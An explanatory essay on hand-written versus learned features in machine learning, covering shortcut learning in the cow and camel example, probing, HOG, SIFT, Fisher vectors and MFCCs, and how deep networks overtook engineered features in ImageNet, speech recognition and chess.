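# Learned features versus hand-written features in machine learning, and what is lost when models choose their own

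## What is a feature, and who chooses it?

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a program computes from raw input and that a model uses to make its prediction. The raw input might be the pixels of a photograph, a sound recording or the text of an email. Examples of features are the share of a photograph's pixels that are green and how often the word "invoice" appears in an email.

For decades, engineers chose the features. They wrote the code for each one before training began, and the model could only weigh the quantities that code produced. These are called hand-written features, and designing, computing and selecting them is called feature engineering. Deep learning instead uses learned features, which are defined during training, usually as the activity of units inside a neural network. Poole and Mackworth (2023) write in *Foundations of Computational Agents* that learned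 features can outperform engineered ones where data are abundant, and that they may have no interpretation that anyone can easily explain.

The word "feature" has a narrower sense in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use it only for a structure in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with that concept. Engineers use the word for any computed quantity that feeds into the prediction, whether or not a person has a name for that quantity.

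### Fixed and trained feature maps

A standard way to write a predictor is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here x is the raw input. The feature map φ (phi) turns x into a list of numbers, called features, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For a two-way choice, a total above zero can stand for one answer and a total below zero for the other.

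With hand-written features, a person fixes φ and training finds only w. *Deep Learning Basics*, a set of Princeton lecture slides by Liang, illustrates this with a colour histogram, which records how much red, green and blue a picture contains. Two pictures with the same colours in different places have identical histograms, so the model gives them the same output whatever the value of w. An engineer who picks this φ has therefore ruled out using shape before seeing any training examples.

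Deep learning gives φ adjustable numbers, θ, so that the predictor becomes f(x) = w · φ(x; θ), and training sets θ and w together. In a neural network, φ is a chain of simpler functions. In their chapter on feedforward networks, Poole and Mackworth write the whole predictor as fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))). Each function is a layer, the number of layers is the network's depth, and each number a layer outputs is a unit. The last layer applies w, and the layers before it make up φ. The list of numbers φ produces for an input is that input's embedding.

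Training usually works by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. The computer runs some labelled examples through the model and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly (in a network, the backpropagation algorithm gets all these slopes in one backward pass through the layers), and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

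θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

L is the loss, and η, the step size, is a small number that the developer picks. The same update applies to w, and the computer repeats it many thousands of times. When φ is fixed and only w is trained, the usual losses have no points where the search could get stuck above the lowest loss. Training φ as well removes that guarantee, and two runs from different starting points may end with different features.

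A quantity becomes part of φ because it lowered the loss on the training examples, and the update has no term for horns or humps. People still choose the layers, the data and the loss. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Held-out data and distribution shift

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and measure accuracy on those. They normally split the data at random so that this test set has the same mix of cases as the training set. Statisticians say that both sets come from the same distribution.

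A random split hides the possibility that the data a model is used on after release may have a different mix from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) observe in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. The mixing destroyed the information about which patterns hold across writers.

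Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained a network on photographs of wild animals from ten of 20 fixed, automatically triggered cameras in the American Southwest. The network misclassified 19.06% of images taken on other days at the same ten sites, and 41.04% of images from nine sites absent from training, although the region and species were the same. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but slightly increased the ratio between them. With cropped images, doubling the number of training pictures from each site raised accuracy at the new sites only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

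### The cow and camel classifier

The usual example of what goes wrong is a network trained to tell cows from camels, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network lowers its training error by classifying the landscape, and then fails on cows standing on a sandy beach. Later papers often describe this as a real result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training the network. Their paper has no camels, but it does show results from a commercial image-tagging service, which labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows at the seaside, the service returned labels such as "beach" and "water", and the closest label to "cow" was "mammal".

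Suppose a developer has a large collection of photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 95% of the animals stand on their typical background, grass for cows and sand for camels. (The numbers in this example are invented, but 95% is realistic for the literature. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses 95%, 97% and 99% in a purely numerical version of the problem.) The developer trains on most of the collection and holds out 1,000 photographs. One possible rule labels each photograph by its background alone. Another uses only the animal's shape and mislabels 8% of photographs on either background, because some animals are far away or face the camera.

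| Held-out photographs | Number | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background rule scores higher than the shape rule on the ordinary test, but it gets every cow in the desert wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst, is 0%, compared with 92% for the shape rule. A developer who looks only at the bottom row of the table will still pick the background rule. If the model is then used in a region where each animal is equally likely to stand on sand or grass, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

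A model that combines both cues does no better than one that uses the background alone. Let φ(x) consist of two numbers, b for the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand) and s for the apparent shape (+1 for cow, −1 for camel). In this collection, grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 95/5 = 19, and a cow's shape multiplies them by 92/8 = 11.5. The weights that minimise the usual loss for this kind of problem are the logarithms of those two numbers, 2.94 for b and 2.44 for s. A cow in plain view on sand therefore scores −2.94 + 2.44 = −0.50, and the model labels it "camel". Because the background has the larger weight, it decides the answer whenever the two cues disagree.

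Both features in that calculation could have been hand-written. Feature engineering keeps the background out of the decision only if the engineer leaves b off the feature list, and doing so causes 30 more errors per 1,000 photographs on the ordinary test. When φ is learned, the engineer has no such list to edit. The background is also easy to learn, and relying on it "barely hurts the loss", in the words of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021).

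Calling shape the "relevant" feature combines several claims. Background and shape both predict the label in these photographs, the background slightly better, and anyone can check that by counting. The developer considers only shape relevant, but that judgment about what makes something a cow is not in the photographs or labels. The model mostly uses the background because of the weights it learned in training. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the developer as having a loose idea of a "true function". The developer knows what the function should output but cannot write down how to compute it, and infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly.

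Real models show similar behaviour, though its cause is hard to pin down. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in typical surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. Models from the CLIP family, which match images with text, do markedly worse on the photographs with unusual surroundings, and *SwordBench* interprets this as a sign that they rely partly on the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remains when the picture is cropped to the animal and the background is replaced with plain grey, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps animals in unusual places also differ in pose or distance from the camera.

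A cleaner test removes the object and keeps the scene. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this test on LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model reported the missing object in 61.2% of pictures that contained only the background, and in 64.8% of pictures from which an editing tool had painted the object out.

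### Intended, unintended and spurious correlations

Bell and Wang use "correlation" broadly, for any observed relation between two variables. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because another variable drives both. Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" for a correlation they consider wrong to use. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), uses both meanings. It first describes the problem as labels correlating with backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, which it calls non-essential, and then gives the statistical meaning.

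A correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a statistician would call the relation between tide and brightness spurious, but Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the opposite case. A variable X₁ causes Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 at σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 at σ² = 20. The predictor relies almost entirely on X₂, which is causally tied to Y, but as an effect rather than a cause. If something other than Y then sets X₂, the prediction fails. Arjovsky and colleagues count this correlation as spurious because they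 use the term for any correlation that one doesn't expect to hold in the future as it did in the past.

The plainer terms "intended correlation" and "unintended correlation" avoid the ambiguity. An intended correlation is a relation between input and label that the developer wanted the model to use. An unintended correlation is one that the model uses although the developer did not want it to, whether or not the relation is causal. Because both definitions depend on what the developer wanted, no statistic computed from the data alone can distinguish the two.

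A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on the standard test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved. At least three features could separate the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that the network could not have inferred it from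 the examples.

A tester can check for a shortcut by deliberately breaking the correlation it relies on, such as by showing a cow on sand to an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on spoken or written instructions. If task A always came with visual cue A during training, and task B with cue B, the test pairs task A with cue B. A robot that follows the cue and ignores the instruction has learned a shortcut.

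### Decodable and used

Hand-written features are named in the code, but finding out what a learned φ contains requires examining the network's internal activity. The most common tool is a probe, a second, usually simple model trained to predict some property from that activity. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it, and used if changing it in the activity changes the network's output.

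A property can be fully decodable from a representation without affecting the model's answer. Take φ(x) = (b, s) again and suppose that training had ended with the weights w = (2.94, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) would recover the animal's shape from φ, but shape would have no effect on the answer because its weight in w is 0.

In practice, a probe can decode a property from a network that does not use it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, decoded an object's colour perfectly from the upper layers of two untrained image networks, which had no task to use colour for. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs. However, a model cannot use information that its activity does not carry. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*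 (2022) therefore treats decodability as necessary but not sufficient for use, and warns that the encoding a probe finds may not be the one the model relies on.

A researcher has to intervene to establish that a model uses a piece of information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends selectively removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. A model can also use information to varying degrees. With the weights 2.94 and 2.44, swapping a cow's shape for a camel's on a grass background lowers the model's confidence in "cow" from over 99% to about 62% but doesn't change the label.

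### The trade-off

A hand-written φ limits the model to features that an engineer thought of and could program. A colour histogram doesn't record shape, so a model that uses only the histogram can't detect a camel's hump, however many camel photos it trains on. Learning φ removes that limit, so the model can pick up regularities that no engineer had noticed or could have programmed.

The hand-written φ also served as documentation. Bell and Wang, whose main subject is how researchers judge which correlations are acceptable, note that feature engineers explicitly stated which aspects of the data they assumed mattered. A colleague could read "average background colour" in the list and object to it before anyone trained a model. The developer of a learned cow and camel classifier probably also assumes that the animal matters and the grass does not, but that assumption no longer has to appear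 in the code, and training runs just as well without it.

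## What did engineers state when they wrote features by hand?

An entry like "average background colour" is easy to object to. Most of the feature maps that engineers used for images and speech were harder to read, with hundreds or thousands of entries that had no everyday name. But a colleague could still inspect the procedure that computed the entries, a short series of operations that each kept some information about the input and discarded the rest.

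### Histograms of oriented gradients

Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, described a feature map, usually called HOG, for finding people in photographs. HOG turns a 64×128-pixel window into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to label the window "person" or "not a person". The program repeats this for windows all over the picture. Zitnick, in *The Dark Ages*, a set of lecture slides on object recognition before deep learning, gives the reasons for this design: pedestrians are "defined by their contours", their texture varies a lot, and the backgrounds are cluttered. HOG therefore records the direction of edges and roughly where they are.

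| Step | What the code does | What the engineer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Subtracts the brightness of each pixel's left neighbour from that of its right neighbour, and does the same vertically. In a colour picture, it keeps the colour channel with the strongest result. | Edges matter. Hue and absolute brightness do not. |
| Orientation | Sorts edge directions into 9 bins of 20 degrees, ignoring which side of the edge is brighter. | A dark coat against a light wall is equivalent to a light coat against a dark wall. |
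| Cells | Adds up the gradients in each square of 8×8 pixels, bin by bin, counting strong ones more. | An edge can move a few pixels without changing what the object is. |
| Blocks | Rescales each group of 2×2 cells by the overall strength of its gradients. | Local lighting and contrast are irrelevant. |
| Window | Lists the blocks in a fixed order. | Position matters at a coarser scale, since heads are usually above feet. |

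If a pixel's right and left neighbours have brightness 120 and 80, and its neighbours below and above have 100 and 70, the differences are 40 and 30. The gradient therefore has strength √(40² + 30²) = 50 and direction arctan(30/40), about 37 degrees. This direction lies between the bins centred on 30 and 50 degrees, so the code splits the 50 units between them, with about 33 going to the first and 17 to the second. Adding 60 to every pixel changes none of these values. Doubling the contrast doubles the strength to 100, but rescaling the blocks cancels the change.

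The window holds 8×16 cells. Blocks overlap by half, so 7 fit across and 15 fit down, and each has 4 cells with 9 bins:

7 × 15 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers

The raw window has 24,576 (three colour values per pixel).

A reviewer could settle some questions about this feature map before anyone trained a model. If she worried that the detector would learn which colours people tend to wear, she could swap the red and blue channels of a photograph and run the code again. All 3,780 numbers would stay the same, because the code uses the gradient from the strongest channel, whichever colour that is. She could also dispute the design by pointing out that road workers wear bright orange to be seen.

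HOG also keeps information about the background. The rectangular window includes some of the area around the person, so kerbs and lamp-posts contribute to the list in the same way as shoulders do. In the cow and camel problem, HOG would discard the green of the pasture but keep the texture of the grass.

### SIFT and visual words

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) divides a small patch of an image into a 4×4 grid and sorts the gradients in each square into 8 directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then scales this vector to length 1, reduces any value above 0.2 to 0.2, and scales the vector again. The cap reflects an assumption that moving a lamp around a curved object changes the strength of some edges a great deal but mostly leaves their directions alone.

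The original version also rotates each patch so that its dominant gradient always points the same way. This helps match two photographs of the same building when the camera was tilted in one of them. Someone building a digit reader wouldn't want this step, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

One photograph yields thousands of such patches, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Csurka, Dance and colleagues solved this in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* by counting. A clustering algorithm first groups a large collection of patch descriptions into, say, 1,000 clusters, called visual words. The program then assigns each patch in a new image to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs, much as a spam filter might count the words in an email.

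The counts contain no positions. *Recognition Techniques, old and new*, a set of university lecture slides from 2025, sums up the approach as "No distinction between foreground and background." This is a serious flaw in the cow and camel classifier, and anyone could deduce it from the code, because patches of grass and patches of cow go into the same count. Engineers partly restored position by making separate counts for different regions of the picture.

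Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, recorded more than counts. They modelled the patches of many images as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters. For each cluster, a Fisher vector then describes how the patches of one particular image differ from the cluster's usual average and spread. The part for the average is

Gₖ = 1/(T√πₖ) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

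T is the number of patches in the image, and xₜ describes patch t. Cluster k has mean μₖ, standard deviation σₖ and share πₖ of all patches, and γₜ(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to it. If an image's patches match their cluster's average, Gₖ is near zero.

In their standard set-up, Sánchez and colleagues compressed each SIFT description to 64 numbers and used 256 clusters. Averages and spreads together give 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers. They computed these for the whole picture and for its top, middle and bottom thirds, for a total of 131,072 numbers.

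The formula adds up the patches as if they were independent, an assumption that Sánchez and colleagues call "generally incorrect". Their patches were 24 pixels wide and started every 4 pixels, so neighbours shared more than 80% of their area. The engineers wrote down this assumption knowing it was false, and they could measure how much harm it did.

Visual words and Fisher vectors are only partly hand-written. Engineers chose SIFT, the number of clusters and the formula, but an algorithm fitted the clusters to data. It used no labels, so this step did not favour patches that help to tell a cow from a camel.

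### Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients

Speech engineers were unusually open about wanting to discard information. In *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, Davis and Mermelstein (1980) say that one purpose of a representation is "eliminating information not pertinent to the phonetic analysis". Of the representations they compared, a set of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) performed best.

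The computation cuts the recording into overlapping windows, 25.6 milliseconds long in their experiments, on the assumption that the sound hardly changes within one. A Fourier transform measures how much energy each window has at each frequency. Twenty overlapping filters then pool the energy into bands, evenly spaced up to about 1,000 Hz and increasingly wide above that. This is the mel scale, which imitates human hearing: people distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones. The code takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, so that a doubling counts the same in a quiet band as in a loud one. Finally it compares the twenty results, Xₖ, with a series of cosine waves:

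cᵢ = Σₖ Xₖ · cos(i(k − ½)π/20), for k from 1 to 20

The first coefficient, c₁, contrasts low bands with high ones, and later coefficients measure finer variation across the bands. Davis and Mermelstein kept the first ten, or in some tests only six.

Keeping so few removes most of the detail about pitch. A voice at 100 Hz has energy peaks every 100 Hz, about 50 of them below the 5,000 Hz limit of their recordings, and ten slow waves across twenty bands cannot represent 50 peaks. They do capture the broad outline of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips. Some pitch detail can remain for high voices, whose peaks are further apart. The list also omits c₀, the overall energy, and therefore the loudness of the window. Davis and Mermelstein conceded that changes in loudness might have helped with pairs such as "pool" and "fool", which their system confused.

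Researchers argued about individual steps in the recipe. In *On the Decorrelation of Filter-Bank Energies in Speech Recognition*, Nadeu, Hernando and Gorricho complained that the cosine step produces numbers with "poor physical meaning", and proposed filtering the sequence of band energies instead. A Mandarin speaker reading the recipe could have raised a larger objection about its treatment of pitch, which distinguishes words in Mandarin.

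The original evidence for MFCCs was narrow. Davis and Mermelstein tested 52 one-syllable words from two male speakers, comparing each man's speech with his own earlier recordings. Using the mel scale raised recognition from 94.7% to 96.5% for one speaker and from 87.6% to 95.0% for the other, compared with a similar method that used evenly spaced frequencies.

### A ratio for credit scoring

Hand-written features for tables of data can be far simpler. A lender might divide an applicant's monthly debt payments by monthly income. Payments of $1,500 on an income of $5,000 give 0.30, and so do payments of $600 on an income of $2,000. If the model receives only the ratio, it cannot distinguish these two applicants, although one has $3,500 left each month after these payments and the other has $1,400.

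A loan officer with no training in statistics can dispute that. She can also ask whether "income" includes overtime, and what the program does when income is zero. These questions are about the feature itself. A reviewer of a HOG detector can question how the list of features is computed, but would struggle to say anything about a particular entry, such as number 2,117.

### Trial and error

Writing good features took experts a long time. Zitnick has a slide headed "25 years of feature designing" with five examples, from a 1986 edge detector to HOG in 2005. His slides also describe where each design stopped working. SIFT, which took patches at distinctive points in a picture, was good at recognising particular flat, textured objects, such as CD covers, and at stitching photographs into panoramas. But those points did not work for recognising whole categories of object, and HOG's designers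 went back to scanning the picture window by window. Experts continued designing features until 2012, when a network with learned features won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Many of the choices came from experiments rather than from any theory of vision. SIFT's designer chose the cap of 0.2 by trying values on pictures of the same objects under different lighting. He chose the 4×4 grid and 8 directions by matching patches against a database of 40,000. A single histogram for the whole patch did badly, results improved up to the 4×4 grid, and finer divisions could make them worse. Training also adjusts numbers until the errors fall, but here a person did it by hand, a few numbers at a time.

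Later engineers found large improvements by changing details that nobody had examined. In *Three things everyone should know to improve object retrieval* (2012), Arandjelović and Zisserman added a few lines of code to SIFT that divide each of its 128 numbers by their sum and take the square root. They called the result RootSIFT and tested it on a search task in which a program gets a photograph of an Oxford landmark and must find other pictures of it. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the correct pictures come first.

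| Search task | SIFT | RootSIFT |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 photographs | 0.636 | 0.683 |
| About 105,000 photographs | 0.515 | 0.581 |
| About 105,000, with a check that the matching patches line up | 0.581 | 0.642 |

On the larger collection, the square root alone therefore gained as much as the whole extra checking stage did with ordinary SIFT.

Taking square roots helps because programs usually compared two SIFT lists by adding up squared differences, and large entries dominate that sum. Suppose two patches have 0.81 and 0.64 in one bin, and 0.04 and 0.01 in another. The differences are 0.17 and 0.03, so the first counts about 32 times as much as the second once squared. With square roots, the entries become 0.9 and 0.8 in the first bin and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second, so both differences are 0.1 and count equally. Arandjelović and Zisserman note that researchers in texture classification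 already knew that plain distances suit histograms badly. The gain is arbitrary only in the sense that nothing about landmarks or photographs suggested a square root, and thousands of people could read the SIFT recipe without noticing that it lacked one.

Fisher vectors have a similar history. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010) changed the method but kept SIFT and a simple linear classifier. Their changes raised average precision from 47.9% to 58.3% on VOC 2007, a standard collection of about 10,000 photographs. In later experiments by Sánchez and colleagues, the most useful single change was taking the square root of each value in the vector while keeping its sign, which raised the score from 49.6% to 57.9%.

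By then researchers had offered several explanations for why taking square roots helped. One was that it compensates for treating overlapping patches as independent. Sánchez and colleagues tested this by varying the spacing between patches. The square root added 1.8 percentage points when the patches did not overlap and 4.5 when they overlapped heavily. This fits the explanation, but the gain without overlap suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

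The same group had justified another step, scaling each Fisher vector to length 1, as a way to cancel differences in how much background a picture contains. If that were the main reason it worked, the scaling should matter less in pictures cropped to a single object. But it still raised the score on cropped pictures from 57.2% to 64.4%. The inventors had probably misjudged why the step worked, even though the operation itself was written out in the code.

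### The menu and the weights

Everything so far concerns φ, the set of features the engineer makes available. *Deep Fisher Kernels* (Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert) describes the SIFT and Fisher vector pipeline as a chain of operations from a gradient filter to the product w · φ(x). In the usual version, the labels "cow" and "camel" affect only the final weights, w.

Engineers who wrote features by hand did not state how much each one should count. HOG's designers stated that edge directions matter and hue does not. Training on examples then gave the outline of a head more weight than the edge of a pavement, just as it set the weights for background and shape in the cow and camel calculation.

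With a linear classifier, a developer can look up the weights after training. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that each feature in such a model has the same importance for every input, and that this importance can be read from the weights. This is a useful check on a credit model with ten features, because someone will notice if the model raises applicants' scores for having more debt relative to income. The weights still have to be interpreted carefully, because the weight on the debt-to-income ratio can change when the engineer adds income as a separate feature.

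A Fisher vector classifier has 131,072 weights for each category. A typical weight applies to the average deviation of one cluster's patches along one compressed direction. A developer can learn almost nothing about which parts of a photograph matter by looking at the weights one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a Fisher vector model that recognised many horses by a source tag printed in the corner of the picture.

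## Why did learned features replace hand-written ones?

The main ideas behind the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest were more than twenty years old. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs were training networks to read handwritten digits straight from pixels, 16 years before Dalal and Triggs published HOG.

### Reading digits from pixels

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) set out the case against hand-written features. The usual recogniser had two parts, a fixed feature extractor and a trainable classifier (φ and w in the notation used earlier). Its accuracy depended largely on whether the designer could think of suitable features, and the designer had to do this again for every new problem. LeCun and colleagues argued that engineers had needed such extractors because older classifiers could handle only short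 lists of numbers and easily separated categories. Since then, computers had become cheap and fast, large collections of labelled examples had appeared, and new learning methods could handle inputs as long as a list of pixels.

Their alternative was the convolutional network. Each of its convolutional layers slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, which gives a map of where some pattern occurs. The weights are set by training. Because a filter has the same weights everywhere, a network that learns to detect a pen stroke in one corner can detect it in the others. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that this design builds in knowledge about shapes, and said that no learning method could succeed without some built-in knowledge.

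"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (LeCun et al., 1998) reported that convolutional networks beat every other method tested on handwritten digits, and that a commercial system built around one was reading several million bank cheques a day.

### Why most of the field was not persuaded

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who was then sceptical of neural networks, recalls in Communications of the ACM that his colleagues regarded the MNIST digits as a "toy" dataset. People at one leading machine learning conference joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance. The few researchers who kept working on neural networks put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, and had little success on the benchmarks others cared about. Malik told one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, that he would have to show results on real photographs.

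The sceptics had reason to doubt, because a digit is a few strokes on a blank background, while cows come in many poses and in front of all kinds of scenery. Networks with many layers had also proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that training them from random weights would never work. Most labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used 1.2 million in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and wrote in a prologue to a later reprint that deep networks had simply needed far more labelled data and computation.

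The prologue also describes an objection that could not be resolved with more data. A top computer vision conference had rejected a paper from LeCun's group because its system was a neural network, which the reviewers thought gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". The reviewers badly misjudged how accurate such systems would become, but they had a point about insight. The HOG paper gave reasons for each step, and a trained network doesn't come with any.

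### The 2012 contest

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning entry scored 15.3%, and the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, scored 26.2%.

The winning figure is itself an average over seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues also give the results for smaller combinations:

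| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Several Fisher vector classifiers (runner-up) | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks | 16.4% |
| Five networks and two with extra training data | 15.3% |

The extra data explains little of the gap, since a single network trained only on the contest's pictures was already 8 points ahead. The same design had a similar lead on the 2010 contest's pictures, with an error rate of 17.0% against 25.7% for the best published Fisher vector system.

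The network had 60 million adjustable numbers in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Its input was the image's pixel values, minus their average over the training set. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, hardware developed in large part for video games.

Many of the 96 filters in the first layer came to respond to edges at particular angles. Training had thus produced something like the first steps of HOG, which Dalal and Triggs had written by hand. Other filters responded to blobs of colour, which HOG discards. The deeper layers also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's top prediction by about 2 percentage points.

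### Speech recognition

Speech engineers were switching to deep networks at about the same time. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised the work of four research groups. Most speech recognisers at the time used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each state fitted a short stretch of the recording, using bell-shaped clusters like those used in the Fisher vector.

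The four groups replaced the mixture model with a deep network that calculated a probability for each state. The networks did better on a variety of benchmarks, "sometimes by a large margin". But they still learned their features from hand-written ones, because their input was several frames of coefficients computed from the sound, like those Davis and Mermelstein had designed.

### Reusing features on other tasks

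Malik was at the workshop where Krizhevsky and colleagues presented their results. He writes that everyone was impressed, but that people argued about whether the method would work for other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce it. He thinks the evidence was clear within a year or two.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) ran new pictures through OverFeat, a public network trained on ImageNet. For each picture they recorded the 4,096 numbers produced by one of the network's last layers, and they trained only a simple linear classifier on those numbers. The feature map was fixed, as with HOG, but it had been learned by training on a different task.

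| Task | Best specialised method | Network features | Network features with extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, accuracy | 64.0% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Flower species, accuracy | 80.7% | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Search for Oxford buildings, mean average precision | 81.7% | 32.2% | 68.0% |
| Search for sculptures, mean average precision | 45.4% | 24.1% | 42.3% |

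The specialised methods in the table did not use features from a deep network. They beat the plain network features on all five tasks. The network features overtook them on the first three only after Razavian and colleagues added cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each picture and raised each feature to a power, much as the Fisher vector engineers had taken square roots. These changes still took far less specialised work than the competing methods. The best competing method for birds used annotations of body parts, and the best for flowers first separated the flower from its background. The detectors in the method for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train.

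The last two rows cover the kind of search that SIFT was good at, recognising one particular object from a new angle. Hand-written features kept a clear lead on Oxford buildings even when Razavian and colleagues compared learned features from many patches of each picture. But the hand-written systems had an advantage here, because their developers had fitted their visual vocabularies to similar collections of photographs.

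Network features improved results most on tasks close to the one the network was first trained on. They scored 77.2% on VOC 2007, where Perronnin and colleagues had reached 58.3% with Fisher vectors. ImageNet contains nearly all the kinds of object in VOC 2007, and the network had already trained on over a million labelled examples. For finding objects within pictures, Razavian and colleagues cite another group's result of 46.2% with ready-made network features, about 10 points above the previous best. Further training on the task itself raised this to 53.1%.

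### Chess

Chess engines used hand-written features for much longer. An engine searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the function used by Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. It was w · φ(s), the formula from the beginning of this subject, where s is the position. The features φ(s) included piece values, pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and whether a player still had both bishops. People set the weights, with some automatic tuning.

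Their own program, AlphaZero, replaced all of this with a network that took the positions of the pieces and a few other facts required by the rules. It had two outputs, v, the expected result of the game, and p, a probability for each move. AlphaZero played against itself and adjusted the network to lower

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1), and π records how often the search explored each move. The first term makes v a better forecast of the result, and the second moves p towards the moves that the search preferred. King safety appears nowhere in the formula, so the network could represent it only if doing so helped with those two predictions.

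AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That is a lead of about 100 points in Elo, the usual scale for chess strength. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer match under tournament time limits. The program won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of only about 50 points.

Neither match isolates the effect of the features. AlphaZero also searched differently, examining about 60,000 positions a second in the second match compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it ran on special chips. AlphaZero did not end the use of hand-written evaluation either. Stockfish still used it in October 2019, when it won a championship final against a neural-network engine that its developers called an evolution of Leela, an earlier open engine. Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, also kept the hand-written features, and its developers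 put it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

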